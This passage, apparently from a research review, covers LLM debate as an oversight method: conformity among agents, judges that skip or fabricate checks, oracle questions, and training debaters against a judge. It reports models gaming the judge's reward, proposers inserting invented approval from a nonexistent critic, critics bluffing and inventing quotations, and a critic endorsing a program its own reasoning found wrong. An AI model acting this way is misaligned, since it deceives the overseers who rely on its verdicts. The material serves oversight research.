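If a is 0.2, this is 0.12 − 0.016 = 0.104, or about 10 per cent. Li and colleagues use the formula only to show the direction of the effect, that groups of easily swayed agents should collapse more often. Real agents share a question and a prompt, so their changes are not independent. If all three always changed together, the probability would be 20 per cent. Agents that abandon the right answer may also choose different wrong answers, leaving no wrong majority, or a plausible argument may lead them to the same one. The formula covers only one round, but 41 per cent of the collapses began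 in round two or three. It also assumes that all three agents start with the right answer. If only two do, the right majority is lost when either of them changes, which has a probability of 36 per cent.

Agents can correct errors on a second attempt without seeing other agents' answers, so comparing a debate with its first vote does not show how much the other agents contributed. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues had agents revise alone from the same starting answers. Across 12 settings, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties were scored as the average result of choosing randomly among the tied answers, revising alone ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from producing fewer ties. Bertalanič and Fortuna found self-correction at least as good as debate, but they used ten agents,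 different models and a confidence score to break ties.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that debate can beat voting when at least one agent has the right answer and the others can recognise it. They divide the effect of debate into right minority answers that the group recovers, right answers that no agent had at first, and right majority answers that the group loses. In an invented set of 100 questions, the first vote is right on 70, and a minority has the right answer on 12 of the other 30. If debate recovers half of those 12, finds two new right answers and loses 5 per cent of the 70, the net gain is 6 + 2 − 3.5 = 4.5 questions.

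The debates used four agents and five rounds with Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B. Some groups consisted of versions of one model, made by adding small random changes to its weights and chosen to complement one another. One such Qwen group debated 300 questions from several academic subjects. At the start, at least one agent was right on 252 questions and the majority was right on 217, so only a minority was right on the other 35. After five rounds, the majority was right on 229 questions and no agent was right on any of the rest. The debate therefore raised the number of questions the majority got right by 12, but lowered the number that any agent got right by 23. A better way of choosing among the first answers could have gained more than the debate did, up to 35 questions instead of 12.

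Zhao and colleagues tested whether a better way of choosing the final answer could explain the gains by itself. Across several groups and question sets, they applied the same selection procedure to the agents' answers from each round. It scored 76.5 per cent on the initial answers and 78.5 per cent on those from round three. The two extra points must therefore have come from the revised answers, but the comparison does not show how much of that gain came from reading other agents' arguments and how much from trying again.

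Another test gives better evidence that agents can respond to reasoning as well as to the number of votes. Zhao and colleagues took right and wrong explanations of equal length, removed all stated answers, and showed them to an agent. In all four combinations of model and question set, the agent favoured the right answer more after reading the right explanation. This does not guarantee a better result. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, all four OLMo groups finished with lower accuracy than their initial vote, even though right minority answers were available.

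The average improvement over voting was modest and uneven. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.8 per cent across eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6 per cent for a majority vote over 20 separate answers. Most of that gain, 2.5 of the 3.2 points, came from a set of only 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30 to 50 per cent. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds, groups chosen for complementary abilities beat ordinary debate by another one to two points.

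### The number of rounds

The first exchange usually has the largest effect. In Shu's experiment it produced 93 per cent of the rise in unanimity. Li and colleagues found that 149 of 253 collapses began in round one, 47 in round two and 57 in round three. Limiting a debate to one round would therefore prevent some errors but leave most of the conformity.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, varied the number of rounds. Three agents based on Llama 3 discussed multi-step reasoning questions from StrategyQA for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds but rose abruptly at ten. This is weak evidence that longer debates do harm, because the pattern is irregular and each length was run only three times. Agents remembered at most two turns, so a mistake from round one could affect round six only if an agent kept repeating it.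 In a separate test with three rounds, adding agents improved accuracy slightly.

The voting rule also affected how often groups reached a decision. When agents could approve as many answers as they liked, 59 per cent of the discussions ended without a decision, often because the agents tied the vote by approving every answer.

### Debates with a separate judge

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared consensus debate with judged debate. In both, pairs of different models had to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake. A pair that was right whenever either model was right would have made 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than the better model alone.

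Neither standard debate protocol reliably beat the better of the two models working alone. Consensus debates scored close to the average of the two models, because the stronger model often gave up a correct view to agree with the weaker one. They beat both models only when the two had similar ability. In competitive debates, the models argued for opposite answers before a judge, which in the initial tests was one of the two debaters. For four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model alone. The main problem in these debates was invented evidence and overconfident claims rather than conformity.

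The size of that drop depends partly on the score, F2, which gives more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall).

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the judge reports. If 60 per cent of responses contain errors, a judge that reports an error in every response scores 88 per cent. A judge that finds 70 per cent of the errors, and whose reports are correct 90 per cent of the time, scores only 73 per cent, although its overall accuracy is higher. Competitive debate sharply reduced recall, so its low score may be partly due to the judge reporting errors less readily.

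In a third protocol, the models had to add missing evidence and accept each other's correct points before a judge decided. It was the only protocol that beat the better single model on average. The debaters also had their quotations checked, looked for flaws in their own claims and stated how confident they were, so cooperation may not be the only reason it worked. Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that this protocol is at least as good as consensus debate, and that consensus debate is at least as good as competition. But they measure competition by its worst possible outcome, in which the debaters' messages are uninformative, and the other two by their best, so the ranking does not show that competition would usually do worse.

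Conformity rates from consensus debates don't apply directly to judged debates, because debaters before a judge gain by keeping their answers. A judge can also choose an answer that a vote would reject, as long as a debater is still arguing for it, but none of the consensus experiments tested whether judges do this.

Unreadable responses are also a problem in any experiment with judges that drops failed debates. Shu's findings on unanimity also apply when several models judge the same debate and then discuss their verdicts. Researchers who want to use disagreement to find doubtful cases should record each judge's verdict before that discussion and before asking any judge to reconsider.

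## Whether judges check what debaters claim

In a judged debate, errors do harm and objections help only if the judge accepts them. When a critic says that a program fails on input 0, the judge can work out what the program does with 0, or just note that the critic objects and the proposer denies the problem. Elasky and colleagues call the second response treating the objection as testimony. In their experiments, debate brought no measurable gain with the judges who often did this.

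### Where debate helped

The proposer-critic debates used five pairs of models, always with a judge weaker than the debaters. Three pairs worked on 976 problems from programming contests. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters had no private information. The baseline was open consultancy.

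Most of the answers were right, so accuracy would flatter a judge that accepts nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they combine precision and recall as in the F2 score, but with equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 75 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75 per cent. Its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

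In the table, the critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge saw only the answer. The critic's agreement or disagreement counts as its verdict. The leads are calculated from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts. The last column gives the share of the judge's right verdicts in which the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the program.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Critic's lead (points) | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Right verdicts with checking, consultancy → debate |
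|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 20 | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 16 | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 12 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | −6 | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 1 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets a simpler prompt. The last two could be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a real gain of three to five points.

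Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In these five pairs, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results cannot show whether one would be enough. Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss critic as about as good as the judge, but by the counts it is six points behind. A judge that ignored such a critic would have lost little. Testing the conditions separately would require pairing a good critic with a judge that does not check its claims.

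The checking rates are also rough. Claude Opus labelled the verdicts, and nobody compared its labels with a person's. Each rate is also based on only 51 to 89 verdicts on the programming tasks. The fall from 82 to 31 per cent is too large to be explained by small samples. The fall from 67 to 53 per cent could be chance, though the rate was only 25 per cent when Qwen3-4B saw nothing from the critic beyond its opening statement.

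Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. With the first pair in the table, wrong acceptances fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent of all verdicts. About a quarter of the programs were wrong, so the judge accepted roughly 61 per cent of the wrong ones after a consultancy and 33 per cent after a debate. For the two puzzle judges, wrong acceptances fell by 9 to 10 percentage points. None of the three judges rejected many more right answers. Elasky and Nakasako found the reverse effect on wrong acceptances when two proposers defended separate programs and both were wrong.

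Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. With the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict on 94 to 99 per cent of the problems whether or not it read the later speeches. With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without improving macro-F1. Adding a second consultant that defended its own answer did not provide the same benefit as the critic. It made no significant difference with Qwen3.5-35B as judge and lowered the score by 5.6 points with Qwen3-4B.

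A stronger judge benefits less from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model they already used for the debaters, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Macro-F1 after debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

### A debate in which the critic agreed

One of the debates that Elasky and colleagues print in full concerns a program that builds trees. A tree is a set of numbered points in which every point except the first, the root, has a parent. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points below it, plus one for the point itself. Given n points and a target s, the program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, with as few branches per point as possible, or print "No" if no tree has that sum.

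The smallest possible total of the subtree sizes is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other point is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has n points, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. The proposer's program mistakenly uses n as the lower limit. With three points the smallest total is 5, but the program prints "Yes" when the target is 3 or 4. The program passed only four of the ten hidden tests.

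Elasky and colleagues describe this debate as a success for the critic, which they say argued from the smallest possible total. In the printed transcript, however, the critic endorses the program. Its private reasoning leaked into its first speech. In that reasoning, the critic works out that two points always give a total of 3, so the program is wrong to accept a target of 2. It then recalls an instruction to present its position as correct, and goes on to call the program "fundamentally correct". The proposer evidently read the leaked reasoning, because it next dismisses the case of two points and a target of 2 as a hypothetical input. The critic replies that it fully agrees, which makes the debate one-sided, with both models defending a wrong answer.

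The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected the program anyway. It derived the smallest total itself and then tried three points with a target of 3, a case that neither debater had tested. The program built a tree with a total of 5. When the same judge saw only the program, it traced the three examples from the problem and one tree with two points, and accepted the program. Something in the transcript probably led it to the better test, most likely the leaked reasoning or the proposer's reply. If so, the debate shows that a judge can follow up a clue that both debaters disown. It is poor evidence that critics persuade judges by arguing, because the judge would have had no clue to follow if the critic had kept its reasoning private.

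Tracing the program by hand reveals a second error, which neither debater mentions. The program is off by one when it numbers the points on each new level. Given three points and a target of 6, it should make point 2 the parent of point 3, but it makes point 3 its own parent. The judge's test could not reveal this, because every other point in that tree is a child of the root. When the judge assessed the program alone, it had marked the numbering safe without checking it, because of a line that only limits how many points go on each level.

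The critic could also have found the second error. It claimed to have traced an example with six points and reported the parents as 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the program prints 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. Both lists describe valid trees with the required total, so the example passes either way. A real trace would still have shown the numbering going wrong. A judge who accepts a debater's trace as a completed check is relying on another unverified claim.

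### Checks that judges skip, borrow or invent

The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler case. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge answered with a table in which the program prints 1 because of a special rule for 0, which the code does not contain. The judge accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

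Other judges checked a good deal, but against a standard they took from the proposer. Elasky and colleagues found that in 89 to 100 per cent of the wrong acceptances on the puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule without testing it properly against the task. In one consultancy, the proposer claimed that a grid consisted of copies and mirror images of the original. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, found that rows of the answer matched this description and accepted a grid with 165 wrong cells, although one of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the description. On the programming tasks, the judge ran through only the debaters' test cases in 35 to 70 per cent of the wrong acceptances.

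Judges can also fabricate a check. In one debate, both models correctly defended a working program, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected it. The judge claimed that the program overwrote the last item in a list whenever a certain index was −1, although the line just above prevents this. It then gave two contradictory traces of the same example, both wrong.

The judge's instructions may have contributed. They told it to trace the program for itself, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, and to find a specific failing input before rejecting anything. Removing these instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 after consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate hardly changed. But removing them lowered gpt-oss-20B's score by 2 to 7 points in every format, partly because more of its verdicts became unreadable. Telling a judge to check therefore does not guarantee better checking,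 and the effect has to be measured for each judge.

Kenton and colleagues had found a similar problem in their 2024 experiments, which used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no significant difference or made them less accurate. They suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning displaced better reasoning from the debaters. This explanation fits the case of the invented bug, but not the puzzle judges, who reasoned for themselves and gained from debate.

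In the same experiments, judges couldn't fully assess the objections they heard. When a consultant chose which answer to defend and had no opponent, judges were about as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the right ones. In the successful pairs of Elasky and colleagues, critics improved the detection of wrong answers while causing few extra rejections of right ones. One difference is that these critics could agree with a right answer, whereas an opponent in the 2024 debates always had to attack it.

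### How people weigh evidence they cannot look up

A person who has not read the source text can't check a debater's facts, only whether they support the conclusion. Participants in Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment were in this position. In debates about four stories, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent person whom many earlier readers had suspected. The techniques used to alter the debates were anchoring, padding a case with extra words, using technical-sounding language and relying on a logical fallacy. Some participants read an unaltered debate, and every participant could earn a bonus by picking the culprit.

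Each technique appeared equally often on the right and wrong sides, so if it had no effect, about half the judges should have sided with the debater using it. Of the 297 people who judged an altered debate, 174 (59 per cent) sided with that debater. Of the 196 who also explained their verdicts in writing, 121 (62 per cent) did.

Participants could not reliably tell when a debater was using a technique. Of those who read an altered debate, 55 per cent reported noticing bias, compared with 49 per cent of those who read an unaltered one. Only 30 per cent identified the side that used the technique. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for other participants, but were no better at identifying which side had used the technique. This makes sense, because a debater with the right answer can pad its speech too. Discounting the padding removes an influence on the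 verdict but adds no evidence about which side used the technique.

The reported percentages imply that participants were right 52 per cent of the time overall and 51 per cent in the unaltered debates. With both debaters quoting true facts, participants did little better than chance. People may rely on style most when the arguments give them little else to judge by, so the techniques could matter less in debates with clearer evidence.

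Some participants did find better evidence. Those whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases, compared with 86 of 186 for everyone else. Most of the difference comes from a story about a stolen necklace, in which the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet and the innocent colonel wore a suit with large pockets. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those misled had reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. The marks and the pockets were both real, but the pockets showed only that he could have carried the necklace away.

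Citing physical evidence did not always help. In another story, people who cited it were right slightly less often than those who didn't. Across the altered debates, people who cited it still sided with the debater using a technique in 31 of 45 cases.

Liu and colleagues also report that participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so this comparison is between two pairs of stories, and the first pair may have been easier. People who explained their verdicts were right 72 and 66 per cent of the time on the two stories where the side accusing the real culprit went first, and 51 and 29 per cent on the other two.

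### What a checked quotation settles

Software can do part of the checking. In the three reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, only the debaters saw the article, and a tool verified their quotations, as in the debates of Khan and colleagues. All judges except Gemma 7B, the weakest, were more accurate with these debates than when they answered alone without the article. But every judge was more accurate when it read the article itself than when it relied on a debate.

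Part of the reason is that debaters choose the quotations, and the tool can't reveal a passage that neither of them quoted. In the clinic example, the tool would also confirm the capacity of 1,500 doses, because the brochure gives that figure, though for a different refrigerator.

Quotation checks therefore work best against fabricated evidence, which was the main problem in Chen and colleagues' competitive debates. They help less when consultants mislead people with genuine quotations, as happened in Khan and colleagues' study.

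### How one check can make a verdict worse

In the experiment with a limited number of questions, mentioned earlier in connection with false premises, judges did worse when they could ask whether a claim was true, and not only whether a quotation was genuine, although this might be expected to help them.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, and the experimenter prepared 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the descriptions and held three debates on each question, each lasting three rounds. The judge saw only the transcript, but it could ask a third copy of the model, the oracle, whether the descriptions supported a particular assertion. The oracle had to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

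| Questions the judge could ask | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which covers 39. A single question raised the larger judge's wrong verdicts from six to 28 and the smaller judge's from 59 to 68. The smaller judge's increase could be chance, but its rise to 83 with two questions probably isn't. The perfect score with 20 questions is encouraging, but a judge that errs in 1.9 per cent of debates would often get 39 in a row right.

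The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without questions and wrong with them. In about 60 per cent of these debates, the larger judge went wrong because the oracle had rejected a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. One judge asked whether the text said that a government body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but did not mention whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", so the honest debater seemed to have made a false claim.

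For the smaller judge, the cause in about 80 per cent of cases was a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as support for the debater's whole argument. Someone checking the colonel's pockets in the necklace story could make the same mistake.

A simple model shows why an oracle that is right more often than not can still do damage. Suppose the judge picks a side from the transcript, asks about one of that side's claims, and switches if the oracle rejects it. Let a be the share of verdicts that were right before the question. Let f be the chance that the oracle rejects a claim made by the right side, and d the chance that it rejects a claim made by the wrong side. The question spoils a × f of the verdicts and repairs (1 − a) × d, so it improves accuracy only if

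d ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a).

If the judge starts with 95 right verdicts out of 100, the right-hand side is 19. An oracle that rejects 15 per cent of the correct side's claims and 30 per cent of the wrong side's has a ratio of only 2. It would turn about 14 right verdicts wrong and correct one or two wrong ones, leaving the judge right about 82 times out of 100. Asking this oracle would help only a judge who was right less than two thirds of the time.

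The larger judge, a 70B model, began with 312 right verdicts and six wrong ones. Switching its verdict at every rejection would have made it more accurate only if the oracle rejected the wrong side's claims more than 52 times as often as the right side's. For the smaller judge, the ratio is about 4.4. The larger judge reached 98 per cent accuracy without knowing anything about the fictional continents, so it must have identified the dishonest side from the arguments alone. Checking claims could therefore improve its verdicts very little, but it might help more in debates that are harder to judge.

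A judge that gave each of the oracle's answers its proper weight would avoid most of the damage. In the example, a rejection is twice as likely for the wrong side, so it should halve the odds that the side is right. A judge that was 95 per cent sure of that side would drop to 90 per cent and keep its verdict. Confirmations deserve even less weight if dishonest debaters also say mostly true things. If the oracle confirms 90 per cent of the right side's claims and 80 per cent of the wrong side's, one confirmation should move an undecided judge from 50 to only 53 per cent.

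### Choosing what to check

The judge in this experiment chose its own questions, and many were poor. A useful question is about a claim that would change the verdict if it were false, such as Plan B's running cost in the heating example. In the clinic example, confirming the campaign's date would not help the judge determine whether the doses fit.

The wording of the question also matters. "Did they pay the penalty without dispute?" combines two claims, and one "no" appears to reject both. Asking separately about the payment and the dispute would have protected the honest debater. A strict fact-checker could have dismissed the gpt-oss critic's objection in the same way. It would have had to say no if asked whether the program prints 0 for an input of 0, because the program prints 4. Asking what the program prints would have exposed the error that the critic had described inaccurately.

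Judges must also check an account against something other than itself. The puzzle judge that compared a grid with the proposer's description could confirm only that the proposer was consistent. Elasky and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test and asking judges to name the check that would best distinguish the proposer's account from the critic's. They also recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge before relying on debate.

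When a debate is about code, a judge could run the program to avoid being misled by false traces or invented bugs. It would still need the right input to try, which a good critic can supply in its opening statement.

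## Whether training debaters prevents these failures

Most of the debaters described so far were only prompted to debate and gained nothing by winning, which may explain why they conceded, overlooked their best replies or accepted false figures. Rewarding debaters for winning during training might fix all three faults. A debater that fell silent would lose and so learn to argue, and the clinic's critic would learn to ask what else is in the refrigerator because that objection wins the debate.

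But the reward comes from the judge, so training strengthens whatever persuades the judge. A critic can persuade the judge by finding a real flaw or by inventing one, and it will learn whichever is easier against that judge.

### Self-play between two debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. They trained the small model Llama 3 8B to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. The model wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. The reward did not use the correct answers. When two copies of the trained model debated, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than before training. Training consultants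 to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

Arnesen and colleagues adjusted their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, using human verdicts. Without that adjustment, it agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

It is less clear that the debaters learned to answer each other. In one comparison, the judge read two consultants' cases side by side, one for each answer, and neither consultant had seen the other's case. This removed most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy, so most of that advantage came from reading two cases and not from the replies. Trained debaters still misused evidence. In a debate about why a family is travelling, one copy of the fully trained model quotes a grandfather's complaint about unreliable "'23 models" as evidence that the family wants to make money.

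### A critic that earns what the proposer loses

Kenton and colleagues trained much stronger models in their 2026 experiments. A proposer solved problems like those in the AIME competition, and a critic replied. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles, with different prompts. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. It voted eight times on each solution, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes accepted the solution, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Working alone, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

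The critic often conceded early in training, but this reward trained it to do so rarely, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Suppose six of eight votes accept a solution when the critic agrees, but only five do when it objects. Objecting then raises the critic's reward from 0.25 to 0.375, whether or not the solution is right. A critic that has learned this objects to nearly everything, so only the content of its objections can help the judge.

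The proposer's accuracy on problems not used in training peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). These figures come from four runs with a critic, three without and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that the peak was higher with a critic, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

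After the peak, accuracy held steady with a critic but fell without one, where the reward kept rising because the proposer was learning to fool the judge. This difference matters more than what happened before the peak, because someone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

To track how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

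MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FN are the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the wrong ones that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If the proposer then becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 69 right and 25 wrong solutions. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, but the MCC falls to 0.29. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

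Slower learning may explain part of that stability. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so the proposer had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge in the same number of steps. Debate also reached a higher peak than the baseline, which a delay in learning wouldn't explain. But a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak by itself, and the three baseline runs can't rule this out because they differed only in their random seeds. A baseline trained at the reduced rate would separate the effect of debate from that of the learning rate.

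The proposer learned to fool the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it saw only one, so comparing solutions did not work as a substitute for criticism.

### What the trained models wrote

One of the printed examples from training without a critic is a puzzle about a boss who delivers nine letters in order during the day, placing each on top of a pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

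The proposer reasons that any selection of letters 1 to 7 may remain, and assumes without checking that letter 9 then arrives and gets typed before them. That gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be finished already, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Summing these over every selection gives 704.

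The proposer's solution also includes comments from a critic who "can't find flaws", although no critic took part. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained invented approval like this, and by 60 per cent almost all did. The judge accepted the answer of 128 and called the reasoning sound, but it misreported that reasoning, putting letter 9 last where the proposer had put it first. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

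When trained with a critic, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts. In one debate, it had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities, E and F, that add up to 8. It showed that E could not be below about 3.62 and assumed that E could equal that value. The critic challenged this assumption, on which the answer depended, as training was meant to make it do. It objected, in fewer than 100 words, that at this value an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer. A rough estimate would not have exposed the mistake, because the proposer's minimum of about 15.86 is close to the true one of about 15.97.

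Other objections were bluffs. One critic claimed that a correct solution about a geometric sequence had an "outcome-changing error" in a special case, but the proposer had handled that case properly. The judge checked the case and accepted the solution. The critic ignored the one point that a sceptic might dispute, whether −2, 0, 0 counts as a geometric sequence, since some definitions exclude a ratio of zero. More often, the critics pointed to skipped steps or quibbled about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

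When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic came to rely mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Judge reliability and proposer accuracy were both highest with a critique and a rebuttal by the proposer, lower with a critique alone and lowest with neither. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. The rebuttals used some poor tactics, including capital letters and accusations against the critic. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal brought no advantage.

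Training also overrode some instructions to mislead. A proposer prompted to give convincing wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. But a critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors, because doing so won debates.

### Penalties, word limits and the final answer

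A debater that expects to lose might send an unusable message to avoid defeat. Kenton and colleagues partly removed this incentive by replacing a player's entire reward with −1 if its output lacked a properly marked reasoning section. A player that loses all eight votes scores no lower than 0, so a malformed message is worse than any defeat. A solution without a final answer in the required format also received a negative reward. These penalties cannot prevent a server timeout. They also don't apply to a well-formed message that contains nothing useful, which only the prospect of losing the votes discourages.

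The critic also needed constraints. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew long and won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer text. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of the work, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques more the further they went over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated again.

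These limits can also cause arguments to go missing. While reasoning privately, a critic may find a subtle flaw but lack the space to prove it to the judge. The three limits gave similar peak accuracy, which suggests that the shorter ones did little harm on these problems. But an error in competition mathematics is often a single step that a critic can describe in a sentence or two. An objection to a long legal argument or a large program may need more space.

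The critic's job was also harder because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Showing that one step is false does not show that the answer is false, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem itself. In the debate about E and F, the judge tried and failed to find the true minimum, then rejected the solution anyway because a crucial step was wrong. The verdict was right, but the same reasoning would have rejected a correct answer that rested on a faulty step.

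A further experiment suggests that the judge is the bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic with rewards based on the true answers. The critic learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore correctly identify a false premise and still fail to get the judge to act on it.

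### Whether the critic has to be honest, or trained

After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as its attacks make the proposer more accurate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who defends a client whether or not the client is guilty.

A debate protocol can train a good proposer even when the judge's verdicts are unreliable. In concurrent work that they discuss, on easier problems, the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic learned to beat the judge with spurious objections. This is possible because the proposer learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of right solutions and 60 per cent of wrong ones, and spurious objections lower both rates by 50 points. The gap is still 20 points, so right solutions still get more reward on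 average and the proposer keeps improving. But the judge now rejects 70 per cent of right solutions, which makes its verdicts a poor way to settle a question.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined how much training the critic contributes. It approximated training by selecting among sampled outputs, which takes less compute. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI and formal proofs in the language Lean. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. Choosing the best of several solutions by the judge's score imitates training the proposer, and choosing the most damaging of several critiques imitates training the critic.

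Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming tasks. Adding a critique removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming tasks and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Optimising the critic made almost no difference on average. Arcadia Alignment calls that result inconclusive because the estimates became noisier as selection grew stricter and some questions left little room for improvement. Its prompts also forbade both sides from conceding, so the experiment could not show whether a reward for winning keeps debaters from staying silent.

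A follow-up suggested another reason for the small effect. Scoring each solution against several critiques helped mainly because averaging reduced noise in the judge's scores. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming tasks with a rebuttal.

Where a stronger critic did help, it usually produced a numerical counterexample. One programming task asks how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which fits the sample in the problem. Two critics tested it on a tree with two arms of length 1, where it gives 6. The weaker critic calculated that the true answer was also 6, and the judge gave the proposer a 59 per cent chance of being right. When the stronger critic calculated 4 instead, the judge put that chance at zero.

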